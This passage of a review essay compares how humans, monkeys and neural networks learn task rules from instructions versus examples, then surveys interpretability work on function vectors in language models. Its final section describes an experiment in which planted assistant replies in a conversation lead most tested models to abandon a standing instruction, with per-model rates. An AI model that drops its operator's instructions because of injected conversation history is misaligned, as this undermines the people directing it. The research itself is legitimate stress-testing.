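Ruge and colleagues looked for a mild form of it in 65 healthy people. Participants read four pairings of words and fingers before each easy block and ten before each difficult block, but they had to use only four of the ten. They made more mistakes and responded more slowly in the difficult blocks. The prefrontal patterns were no less distinct in those blocks, although they should have been if the mistakes came from damaged memories of the rules. They tended to be slightly more distinct, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.074).

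People who did better on a test of abstract reasoning made fewer mistakes, with correlations of about 0.3, but the number of digits people could remember was not significantly related to accuracy. Ruge and colleagues suggest that participants often retrieved the right rule but had too little control left to suppress another response, such as one they had just been making. This fits earlier work linking goal neglect to general intelligence, as well as evidence, noted by Hampshire and colleagues, that frontal damage can leave people unable to override their habits.

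The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the participants to state the rule after a mistake. Someone who confidently misremembers a rule could also produce a stable pattern. From the second use of a word onwards, the researchers also counted a response as accurate if it matched the person's previous response to that word. A participant who always pressed the same wrong button would therefore have had only one mistake recorded for that word.

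A better test has to measure knowledge and action separately. In *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, Baumann and Ruge (2025) designed one around prohibitions, such as "if castle, do not press the middle button". The participant has to press the left or right button instead, so the rule they were told differs from the rule they carry out. A recognition test afterwards checks whether they still remember that "castle" was originally paired with the middle button.

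Their choices also suggest which rule they are using. A participant who keeps switching between left and right for "castle" is probably going back to the prohibition each time. One who settles on the right button has probably formed a new rule, "castle, right".

Earlier work on negation shows that this conversion can fail because people can understand a prohibition and still be drawn towards the action it forbids. In one experiment that Baumann and Ruge describe, the command "not right" first caused slight activity in the motor cortex for a movement to the right, and then activity for the correct movement. In another, people tended to drift towards the forbidden response even after extensive practice.

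### Different routes in, a shared rule in use

The human results suggest that instructions and demonstrations will affect a language model differently while it reads the prompt but lead to similar internal activity when it applies the rule. Equal accuracy would not be enough to confirm this, because the prediction is about how the model represents the rule.

Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in people, because they can restart the same model afresh repeatedly. They can state a rule in one prompt, demonstrate it in another, and compare the activity each produces for the same new question. A classifier trained to identify rules from the activity produced by instructions should also identify them from the activity produced by demonstrations. Two wordings of the same instruction would provide a baseline, since even they will not produce identical activity.

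The comparison has to control for the answer. If both prompts lead to "left", activity in the last layers will be similar just because the model is about to produce the same word, much as the motor cortex is active in similar ways whenever people use the same finger. One solution is to use two rules that give the same answer to the test question, such as "left for buildings" and "left for large things" when the question is about a castle. If the model uses a shared code for rules, its activity should still depend on which rule is in force, whether the prompt stated the rule or demonstrated it with examples that rule out the other.

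Goal neglect suggests a further test, in which a researcher gives a model an instruction that conflicts with a strong habit from training and looks for cases where it answers out of habit. If the model can still state the instruction correctly, and its internal activity still distinguishes that instruction from others, the failure lies in applying the rule. The researcher could then insert activity from a prompt where the model did follow the same instruction, one layer at a time, to help locate where the habit overrides the instruction. When a model learns a rule in training, its ability to state the rule can also differ from its ability to follow it, but finding this gap requires different experiments because the rule is no longer in the prompt.

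## Building new tasks from familiar rules

Each rule that Fregni and colleagues taught linked one drawing to one button, so knowing three of the rules did not help with a fourth. Everyday instructions are usually easier because most of what they contain is familiar. Someone cooking a new dish from a recipe already knows how to chop, fry and boil, and only has to learn how the recipe combines these steps.

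Psychologists use the term rapid instructed task learning for the ability to perform a new task straight from instructions, usually at the first attempt. The review *Rapid instructed task learning* explains that a macaque needs weeks or months of training to learn to respond when one picture matches the one before it, whereas a person can do this as soon as somebody explains the task.

A compositional code could explain this speed. If the brain represents tasks using parts they share, it can assemble a new task from parts it already has. The alternative is a conjunctive code, in which each task has its own representation that cannot be reused for any other task, even a similar one.

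### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

To study first attempts, an experimenter needs many new tasks of the same kind. Cole (2009), in *The Biological Basis of Rapid Instructed Task Learning*, created them by combining twelve simple rules.

One instruction was "SWEET", "SAME", "LEFT INDEX". After reading it, participants saw two words, one after the other, and had to decide whether each named something sweet and whether the two answers were the same. If the answers were the same, the correct response was the left index finger, and otherwise the left middle finger. For example, participants should use the index finger for "grape" and "apple" because both are sweet, and also for "salt" and "vinegar" because neither is. They should use the middle finger for "grape" and "vinegar" because only one is sweet.

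| Kind of rule | Options |
|---|---|
| Sensory | SWEET, SOFT, LOUD, GREEN |
| Logical | SAME, JUST ONE, SECOND, NOT SECOND |
| Response | Left index, left middle, right index, right middle |

JUST ONE is satisfied if exactly one answer is yes, SECOND if the answer for the second word is yes, and NOT SECOND if it is no. Combining one rule of each kind gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. Participants practised four of these for two hours on an earlier day and first saw the other 60 in the scanner. Each of the twelve rules appeared in exactly one of the four practised tasks.

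The 15 participants were right on 92.2% of first trials with a new task and 94.3% of first trials with a practised one. Guessing between two fingers would give 50%. The 2.1-point advantage for practised tasks was statistically significant, but surprisingly small after 90 trials of practice.

Participants had a few seconds to prepare after each instruction, which may have hidden some of the difficulty of doing a new task. In *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* (2018), new tasks impaired performance most when preparation time was short. When people could set their own pace, they prepared longer for new tasks, and the extra time was associated with better performance.

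Practice with the rules seems to help people with new combinations of them. In *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011) gave 28 other people the same tasks with tighter time limits. Participants got 58% of first trials right on the tasks they were about to practise, and 71% on new combinations after practice (p = 0.046). The researchers left out the first task each person learned, so the improvement does not come from learning the format during that task. Some of it could still come from getting used to the pace.

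### Assembling a task or recalling it

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people read the instructions for a new task than for a practised one, while the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, was less active. Both differences reversed on the first trial.

*Prefrontal dynamics underlying rapid instructed task learning reverse with practice* (2010) supported this order with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity much more precisely than fMRI. According to the paper, people prepare for a new task by loading the separate rules and then combining them. For a practised task, they recall the whole combination first and then its rules. This fits the extra rostral prefrontal activity that Stocco and colleagues found when people carried out new strings of arithmetic.

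However, the design made practised tasks unusually easy to recall. The border around the first cue showed participants whether the task was practised, and each rule belonged to only one practised task, so the first rule was enough to identify the other two. If there had been dozens of practised tasks that shared rules, participants would have had to read all three rules before they could recall the task, and the order of activity might have been different.

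### Reading the rule of a new task

The reversal shows that practice changes how people prepare, but not whether the brain represents SAME the same way in every task that includes it. To find out, Cole and colleagues reanalysed the scans of 14 participants. They trained a classifier to identify the four logical rules from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during practised tasks, then tested it on the 60 new tasks. It was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance (p ≤ 0.001).

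This test is hard to pass by detecting the wrong rule. Suppose a participant had practised SAME only together with SWEET and LEFT INDEX. The classifier could then have learned to detect SWEET instead of SAME and still have classified the practised tasks perfectly. But 15 of the new tasks contained SWEET, and only three of those also contained SAME, because the participant had already practised the fourth such combination. A classifier that labelled every task containing SWEET as SAME would therefore have been right for 20% of those 15 tasks, which is worse than chance.

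The classifier could do better than chance only if part of the activity for SAME stayed similar when the other rules changed, as it would in a compositional code but not in a purely conjunctive one. The participants also had no reason to separate the rules during practice, since no two of their four tasks shared a rule.

The classifier may have detected the word "SAME" rather than the rule, since the word appeared on the screen in both practised and new tasks. Cole and colleagues answer that the sensory and response rules also appeared as words, but the classifier could not reliably identify them from the lateral prefrontal cortex. It could identify the response rules from the part of the cortex that registers touch, so the data were good enough. This reply is strong but has a slight weakness, because the left lateral prefrontal cortex did distinguish the sensory rules somewhat better than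 chance, mostly because of the rule SOFT.

Differences in difficulty do not seem to explain the classifier's success. People were slightly less accurate with SAME (89%) than with the other rules (93% to 95%), but the classifier was no better at separating rules that differed more in difficulty. It might have detected whether people needed to remember the first word, which they could ignore under SECOND and NOT SECOND. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier separated five of the six possible pairs of rules, and only four of the six combine a rule that needs both words with one that needs only the second.

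The origin of the reusable code is also unclear. The participants had used the words "same" and "second" in many situations before the experiment, so their representations of these rules may have become reusable over a lifetime. The result therefore does not show that people automatically divide a newly practised task into parts.

Finally, a reusable code could exist alongside a conjunctive one. Cole and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may hold a code specific to each task, which coordinates the reusable rules. Later work cited in Badre's *Cognitive Control* (2024) offers some evidence that the brain uses the rules that the classifier found, since stronger representations of this kind correlated with better performance.

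### Two rules at once

Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012), in *Compositionality of rule representations in human prefrontal cortex*, had already found signs of a compositional code with simpler rules. Their participants remembered either a single rule, such as "if there is a house, press left", or a compound of two, such as that rule and "if there is a face, press right". A classifier trained on the activity patterns for single rules could identify the compounds. The review *The Structural and Functional Organization of Cognition* places this result in the lower part of the right prefrontal cortex.

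Cole and colleagues object that the two rules never had to work together. A participant who sees a house needs only the house rule, so the brain might store the two rules separately. In "SWEET, SAME, LEFT INDEX", the logical rule depends on the answers from the sensory rule, and the response rule depends on the logical rule's result. Finding a reusable code in this kind of task is therefore more informative about how people build tasks.

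Compound rules also limit how small the parts can be. Suppose the brain represented a compound rule by adding up its patterns for "house", "left", "face" and "right". "House left, face right" and "house right, face left" would then have the same total, so people couldn't tell the two instructions apart. The brain must therefore either treat "house, left" as one part or also record which parts go together. Cole's tasks avoid this problem because they contain only one rule of each kind.

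### Monkeys that worked out the rules

All of these participants received their rules in words. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for reusable parts in the neural activity of two monkeys that received no instructions. The monkeys saw pictures that varied in shape, from a "bunny" to a "tee", and in colour, from red to green. They answered by looking towards one of four corners.

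| Task | What matters | Correct eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

C1 therefore combines the colour judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1. Once a monkey was getting at least 70% right, the task changed without warning, and the monkey had to work out the new one from its rewards. It soon recognised C2, because only that task used the other diagonal, but it took much longer to tell S1 from C1. Between the 15th and the 75th trial after a change, accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in S1 and from 62% to 77% in C1.

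Meanwhile, the researchers recorded individual neurons, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The firing rates of these neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a 480-dimensional space. The directions in that space that separate red from green form a colour subspace. Two tasks share the subspace if the same directions separate red from green in both.

A classifier trained to tell red from green during C2 could also do so during C1, and vice versa. The two tasks require different eye movements for the same colour, so the classifier was not just detecting the movement. A classifier for eye movements also transferred between S1 and C1.

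During C1, the shared colour signal appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement signal. On trials when the colour signal was stronger, the later movement signal was stronger too, but only along the diagonal that C1 uses. This is better evidence that the brain uses the colour code than successful decoding alone, because it links the code to the movement signal that followed on the same trial.

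The colour code generalized across tasks best in the lateral prefrontal cortex. It generalized less well, and later, in the parietal cortex and two other cortical regions. It did not generalize significantly in the striatum, although a classifier could read colour there within a single task. The comparison is uneven, since the researchers had 149 neurons from the striatum and only 64 from the parietal cortex. The tasks shared a movement code in every region.

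The monkeys trained for months, and the researchers never gave them a fourth task. The experiment therefore shows that the brain reuses parts among tasks it knows well, but it did not test whether the monkeys could use those parts to get a new task right at the first attempt, as people did in Cole's experiment. Earlier recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex had suggested conjunctive codes. Tafazoli and colleagues think their result may differ because their monkeys had to keep working out which task applied.

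### Compositional codes and the case for separate systems

The monkeys developed reusable rule codes in the lateral prefrontal cortex through trial and error, so the presence of such codes is weak evidence for a special instruction system. A compositional code in a person who has just read an instruction could come from the same mechanism that produced the monkeys' codes.

People also form abstract rules from examples. In *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* (2025), Zheng, Garvert and colleagues had Dutch speakers study 30 invented words with their meanings. The suffix "-kla" reversed a word's meaning, so "good-kla" meant "bad", and the prefix "kla-" meant a young version of the thing. Nobody told the participants these rules. They then read new words in a brain scanner, such as "short-kla", which should mean "long".

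Representations of the abstract rules appeared in frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain, a network much like the one that instruction studies describe. The researchers had predicted the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex instead, so they weren't looking for a match with the instruction studies. The hippocampus may still matter for other material, since Liang (2025) found that it formed an abstract representation of the structure shared by several rules in a different generalization task.

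Two other studies had similar results. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (Vaidya, Jones and colleagues, 2021), people had to apply what they had learned to new conditions without feedback, and the left lateral prefrontal cortex represented the abstract structure of the task. According to *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, rats and people find rules by testing one hypothesis after another, instead of learning the right action for every combination of cues. Prefrontal activity in both species showed traces of these hypotheses.

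Instruction still matters. A monkey needed dozens of trials to discover which of two familiar tasks was in force, whereas Cole's participants learned which of 64 tasks to do from three words. Instructions may mainly provide a fast way to select and combine parts that the brain could also have reached through experience, in which case the two routes differ in how they select the parts.

Fast selection may not require human language. People can assemble furniture from wordless diagrams. Kanzi, a bonobo that understood dozens of English words, carried out new requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" with 74% accuracy, about the same as a two-and-a-half-year-old child.

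### A network that follows written instructions

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) built a working model of how a sentence could select the right parts. They used a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can retain information about earlier inputs. They trained it to do 50 simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli, or of the weaker one.

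A pretrained language model turned each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a sentence, and the network received this list along with the stimuli. The researchers trained each network on 45 tasks, then tested it on the other five, giving it an instruction for each but no practice.

| What described the task to the network | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| An unrelated code for each task | 39% |
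| GPT-2, a next-word predictor | 57% |
| Word counts only | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL, about 15 times larger | 68% |
| SBERT, trained on sentence meaning | 79% |
| Larger SBERT | 83% |
| Hand-made list of the task's parts | 88% |

The best network given instructions performed nearly as well as the one given a perfect list of parts. When the researchers gave networks the instruction for a different task, performance on unseen tasks collapsed, so the networks were using the meaning of the sentences.

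Embeddings from next-word predictors did worse than SBERT's, and those from the smaller GPT-2 were less useful than word counts. SBERT had received extra training on the logical relations between pairs of sentences, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. Riveland and Pouget summarized the final layer of each language model and left its weights unchanged in the main comparison, so GPT-2 may have represented the meaning of instructions in a form that the recurrent network couldn't easily use. GPT-2 is also small by current standards. For both reasons, the results don't show that next-word prediction fails to teach a model what instructions mean.

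### Adding and subtracting tasks

The arithmetic of vectors shows why the layout of the embeddings matters so much. Suppose a network has learned three tasks, and that two numbers are enough to represent each one:

strongest light = (3, 1)

weakest light = (1, 3)

strongest sound = (5, 0)

The network has never practised choosing the weakest sound. If the code is compositional, the step from "strongest" to "weakest" is the same for sounds as for lights, so the network can get there by subtraction and addition:

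weakest sound = weakest light − strongest light + strongest sound

= (1, 3) − (3, 1) + (5, 0) = (3, 2)

An instruction whose embedding is near (3, 2) will then put the network in the right state, even though the network has never been in that state.

Now suppose the tasks have unrelated codes, as in the first row of the table. The three known tasks could be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), in the same order, and the new one (0, 0, 0, 1). The same sum gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), which has nothing in common with the new task's code. The network with unrelated codes still scored 39% because many tasks share requirements, such as waiting for a signal before responding.

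Riveland and Pouget found that in the networks that generalized well, the sentence embeddings and the recurrent network's activity were arranged in similar ways, according to the parts of the tasks. The embedding of an instruction, in effect, already represented how the parts of its task combined.

Artificial networks can also reuse parts without language. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes recurrent networks that reused patterns of activity from earlier tasks when they learned a slightly different one. Networks without relevant earlier training struggled. Riveland and Pouget's network could work out an unseen task from feedback on its movements and then produce a written description that a second network could follow. Trial and error and instruction can therefore lead to the same representation in an artificial network, but this does not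 show that they do so in a brain.

### What sharing costs

Tasks that share parts can interfere with each other. Badre gives the example of talking to someone while writing a text message. Speaking and typing draw on the same store of words, so a person may say a word they meant to type. A conjunctive code avoids this interference, but a system that uses one has to learn each task from scratch.

The monkeys' mistakes fit this description. Over the first 20 trials of a C1 block, they did about ten percentage points worse when the blocks ran S1, C2, C1 than when they ran C1, C2, C1. At first, their prefrontal neurons still carried information about shape, which no longer mattered, but this information faded as the monkeys discovered the task. Tafazoli and colleagues found that the monkeys limited the interference by strengthening relevant signals and weakening irrelevant ones.

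Similarity between tasks can hinder people as well. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found that people who trained on tasks with a similar underlying structure did worse than those who trained on dissimilar ones, although the researchers had expected similarity to help. *The task novelty paradox* argues that instructions can cause a related problem, because a plan that someone has prepared from an instruction can be triggered in the wrong situation, like a reflex.

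Composition can also fail because the learner never identifies the parts. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, everyone scored above chance on the invented words they had studied, but four of the 43 people recruited did not learn to generalize the rules. The researchers counted people as failing to generalize if they either rejected more than half of the new words that followed the rules or found a meaning in more than half of those that had none. People can evidently remember examples without extracting the rule, even after three hours with the material. The researchers excluded these four people from the analysis, so the brain results describe only people who succeeded.

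### New combinations in a language model

The human and animal results suggest that a language model with reusable parts should handle new combinations of familiar rules, and that tasks sharing those parts should interfere with one another. Researchers could adapt Cole's 64 tasks to test this, preferably with invented names for the rules, since "sweet" and "same" appear in a great many contexts in a model's training data.

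Four training tasks would be too few for a model that had only demonstrations, because if three invented names always appeared together, the examples would not show which name referred to which rule. A code that adds its parts needs one starting vector, plus three difference vectors for each of the three kinds of rule, or ten vectors in total. Ten well-chosen tasks could therefore determine the code for all 64 tasks. Definitions of the twelve names would supply the same information without demonstrations, so the experiment could compare learning from definitions with learning from demonstrations on the same new combinations.

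Reusing a rule across tasks should also cause a particular kind of mistake. A model that has learned tasks like C1 and C2 should sometimes judge the colour correctly but give the response that belongs to the other task. It should do this more often than it confuses tasks with no parts in common. Among models trained in different ways, those whose internal codes for a shared rule are more similar across tasks should be better at new combinations and more prone to this mistake.

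Finding this trade-off in language models would not show that they work like the prefrontal cortex, because any system that shares parts between tasks can face it. The case for a similarity would be stronger if the brain evidence also predicted which parts a model shares. In the monkeys, the movement code was shared everywhere, but the colour code was shared mainly in one region. A comparable result in a model would be a response code that generalizes across tasks in most layers and a category code that does so in only a few.

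The interference should also depend on whether the model learned the tasks from a prompt or through training. A model that receives each task in a fresh prompt has no equivalent of the monkey's lingering attention to shape, but two tasks in the same prompt could interfere with each other. Two tasks learned through training could also interfere, because further training on one may alter a part of the model that both use and so change how it performs the other, even if the other task never appears in the new training data.

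## Instructions and examples in a prompt

Two different prompts can lead a language model to answer "Cairo". One lists countries with their capitals (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris) and ends with Egypt. The other is the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", followed by Egypt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared what happens inside the same model when it reads each kind of prompt.

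### How to compute a function vector

The method comes from earlier work by Todd and colleagues on demonstrations. The researcher runs the model on many country-capital prompts that it answers correctly and records the average output of every attention head at the last token, just before the answer. The next step is to shuffle the capitals in the examples, so that Japan might come with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The model then has little reason to answer "Cairo". The researcher replaces the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and checks how much this helps:

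effect of head h = P(Cairo, shuffled prompt with h replaced) − P(Cairo, shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 4% to 6%, the head's causal effect is 0.02. The researcher repeats this for every head and every task, and keeps the 20 heads with the highest average effect. The function vector for capitals is the sum of those heads' average outputs on good country-capital prompts:

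v = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₀

The same 20 heads serve every task, but their outputs differ between tasks, so each task has its own vector. Adding v to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers can make the model answer with a capital when the prompt contains only the question about Egypt.

To extend this to instructions, Davidson and colleagues needed a counterpart to the shuffled examples. They replaced the instruction with text that carried no information about the task but had similar length and about the same probability under the model. The replacements were strings of unrelated tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles, and instructions for other tasks, such as "Create a plural from this". An instruction for the wrong task still indicates that there is a task, so the three baselines isolate slightly different things. The researchers averaged the results over all three.

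The researchers tested about 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and picking the animal from a list. A larger Llama model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

With only the question in the prompt, the models got less than 20% of answers right. Adding an instruction vector raised this to more than 50% in the best models. Real instructions gave 83% and 85% in the two post-trained Llama models at the centre of the study, so the vector reproduces much of an instruction's effect, but not all of it.

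### Mostly different heads

The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and four in those with 8 billion. If a model used one mechanism for both kinds of prompt, the two lists should be largely the same.

Two unrelated lists of 20 heads could share some heads by chance, on average 20 × 20 divided by the number of heads in the model. That is 0.6 heads for the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), and 0.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 (32 layers of 32). Random lists drawn from 1,024 heads would share four or more less than once in a thousand draws, so the actual lists are clearly related, even though most of their members differ.

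This calculation slightly overstates how surprising the overlap is, because it treats every head as equally likely to make a list. If only a third of the heads were realistic candidates, we would expect 1.8 shared heads by chance in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger. The observed numbers are still higher, but in the larger model, four shared heads against an expected 1.2 is much less striking than four against 0.4.

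The lists could also differ because the method is noisy. The instruction lists changed little between short and long instructions or between the three baselines, which is some evidence against this. However, the researchers ran each condition with a single random seed, so we don't know how closely two separately computed demonstration lists would agree.

The human experiments suggested that instructions and demonstrations would affect a model differently while it reads the prompt but lead to similar activity when it applies the rule. Davidson and colleagues took their measurements at the last token, when the model is about to apply the rule, and still found mostly different heads for instructions and demonstrations. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction. However, the shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more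 alike. Those outputs are averages over many countries, so they can't be alike just because the model was about to produce the same word, though they could reflect the kind of word.

### Is this a double dissociation?

The average effects of the two sets of heads in the post-trained 8-billion model, in percentage points of probability, look like one:

| Heads chosen with | Effect with shuffled examples | Effect with uninformative instructions |
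|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

But the crossover in this table is guaranteed because the researchers chose the heads with the highest effects in each column, and any two different sets chosen this way would produce it. Only the size of the differences is informative. Even the smallest number in the table is about 170 times the effect of a typical head in the same column, so heads chosen for one kind of prompt also help with the other. The four shared heads may provide much of that help.

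The experiment also restores a head's activity while the model processes a prompt that doesn't produce it, so it can't replace a lesion-style test that switches heads off on a good prompt.

Davidson and colleagues then built function vectors from the heads for one type of prompt, using those heads' activity during the other type. Vectors built from the instruction heads' activity during demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than vectors built from the demonstration heads' activity during instructions. They concluded that following instructions relies on heads that already play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. This would make learning from examples the more basic ability.

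The effects in the table agree with this in absolute terms, since 0.37 is more than 0.19. Davidson and colleagues point out that a general tendency for heads to have larger effects with examples can't explain this, since the median head has a larger effect with instructions. The top heads do have larger effects with examples, though, and the asymmetry reverses when the effects are measured relative to theirs. The instruction heads achieve 25% of the best heads' effect with examples, and the demonstration heads achieve 28% of the best heads' effect with instructions. In the other three Llama models, the demonstration heads are also ahead by this measure, with 33% to 50% against 16% to 23%. The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on the scale, as it did in some of the dissociations in category learning. The accuracy results don't depend on the scale, but those experiments change the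 heads and the recorded activity at the same time, so the advantage could come from either.

### Adding both vectors, and the effect of post-training

In most models, adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues took this as evidence that the two carry different information. As a control, they also added the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both vectors, so part of the gain comes from increasing the strength of a helpful vector. The result is therefore weak support for the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples, although the practice may be good for other reasons.

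Instruction vectors depended more on training than demonstration vectors did. Demonstration vectors worked in OLMo-2 models from every stage of training. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and improved after fine-tuning on example responses. They improved again after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made almost no difference.

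With real instructions, the base OLMo model was right 82% of the time and the final one 84%, so post-training didn't make the model much better at these tasks. It did make it possible to extract a good vector from a few heads. The base model must already have been following instructions in some way that the method captured less well.

Vectors from post-trained models also worked in several of the base models, though not in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and sometimes worked almost as well as in the models they came from. So a base model can often use a clear signal about the task that it doesn't produce itself, at least not in the same heads.

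### What later work adds

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the instruction's effect earlier in the prompt. They gave OLMo-2 models instructions such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color", followed by an animal, and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. They then ran the model on the animal alone, with a meaningless filler token in front, and inserted the saved activity at the filler. This raised the right answer in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model had therefore formed a usable summary of the instruction before it processed the animal's name.

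Examples may work differently. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors from examples tend to be effective only at the colons that cue an answer. If both results hold up, the model assembles the task at different points for instructions and examples, and uses different heads. But the results come from separate studies with different methods, so a direct comparison would have to follow both kinds of prompt token by token in one model.

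Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that inserting the saved activity at two layers together often helped more than the sum of what each layer did alone. This is a problem for methods that test one component at a time. For example, if restoring component A or B alone improves the answer's score by 1, but restoring both improves it by 5, a researcher who tests them one by one will rate both as minor. The researchers saw the same pattern in the model's raw scores for the answer and in its rank, though part of the effect on rank could be an artefact, because moving an answer from second place to first counts for much more than moving it from tenth to ninth.

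This matters for the first study because Davidson and colleagues chose their heads one at a time. They found that instruction heads had smaller effects than demonstration heads, and inferred that the model spreads an instruction over more heads. The smaller effects could also mean that instruction heads work mainly in combination. If so, the list of 20 may have left out important heads, and the count of shared heads could be too high or too low. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whole layers, so applying their result to individual heads is an inference.

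Their results on base models may explain part of the puzzle about post-training. In both base and post-trained models, a simple classifier could identify the task in an instruction with more than 98% accuracy. In their account, base models already form the summary, but only post-training lets it select which later heads take part. As evidence for selection, they traced attention in the 1-billion-parameter models and found that early layers used nearly the same heads for different instructions, while later layers used different ones. A lack of selection in base models would explain their weaker instruction vectors, but it is still unclear how the base OLMo model got 82% of answers right.

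A second complication is that some heads suppress the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models four examples of number pairs labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7". Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some ("writers") supported the correct label and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one model, switching off the writers weakened support for the correct label by about as much as switching off the cancellers strengthened it. Switching off both left support almost unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that none of the heads mattered.

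The roles also depended on the task. The cancellers from the number tasks still interfered with correct answers on country-capital prompts, but one group of them supported correct answers about antonyms. A list of heads based on averages over 50 tasks can hide this kind of change, and a list of the 20 most helpful heads leaves out cancellers by design. Wang's models were barely better than guessing, with 55% to 61% of answers right. The study also used only examples, so it is unknown whether instructions also involve cancellers.

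Function vectors may also miss some task representations. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies another set of heads that represent the task in the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads. Davidson and colleagues had noted that their method could not rule out a common representation.

The later work therefore supports the claim that models have some mechanisms specific to instructions, but it weakens the evidence about how many of those mechanisms are also used to learn from examples. The overlap of four or seven heads is the result of one way of measuring this.

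### When the examples contradict the instruction

When the instructions and examples in a prompt conflict, the model's answer shows which has more influence. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to do one thing throughout a conversation, then filled the conversation with up to 50 planted replies in which the assistant did something else. For example, they told a model to answer every question with "USA", but every planted reply was "EU". They then asked one more question and let the model answer freely.

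In the fixed-answer tests, the instruction was to reply with one exact phrase. In the varied-answer tests, it was to do something that produces a different reply each time, such as translating the question into Russian while the planted replies were in French. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all the numbers of planted replies, and the smallest number of planted replies at which it followed the instruction half the time or less. The models were available in early 2026 and answered without step-by-step reasoning.

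| Model | Fixed answer: followed | Fixed answer: half or less at | Varied answer: followed | Varied answer: half or less at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
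| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Most models abandon an instruction after enough contrary examples, but the number needed ranges from one to more than 50. Neither size nor general ability explains the differences in the fixed-answer tests, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for the two Llama models.

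The content of the instruction mattered in some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as always answering "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to give the opposite answers. In OLMo 3.1, preference training raised the average rate of following instructions from 4% to 11% in the fixed-answer tests and from 4% to 22% in the varied ones, and later reinforcement learning added nothing. In the OLMo-2 models, preference training also improved instruction vectors, and reinforcement learning again made almost no difference. These results suggest that stronger instruction vectors may help a model resist contrary examples, but nobody has tested this.

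To find out why varied answers were easier to protect, Camassa and Shiller tried two more conditions on three models. In one, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", while the planted replies all consisted of the word "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals, while the planted replies were about geography, or the other way round. GPT-5.2 followed the labelling instruction 17% of the time and the writing instructions 79% and 94% of the time. Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Llama 3.3 showed the opposite. In two of the three models, then, variety in the replies helped and having to think about the question did little.

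Camassa and Shiller suggest that a repeated phrase activates attention heads that copy earlier text, whereas varied replies depend on something more like a function vector. They did not test this by examining the models' internals. If they are right, the fixed-answer tests provide little evidence about learning a rule from examples, because a model can repeat "EU" without learning anything about the task. The varied-answer tests are closer to the country-capital prompts, where copying an earlier capital gives the wrong answer.

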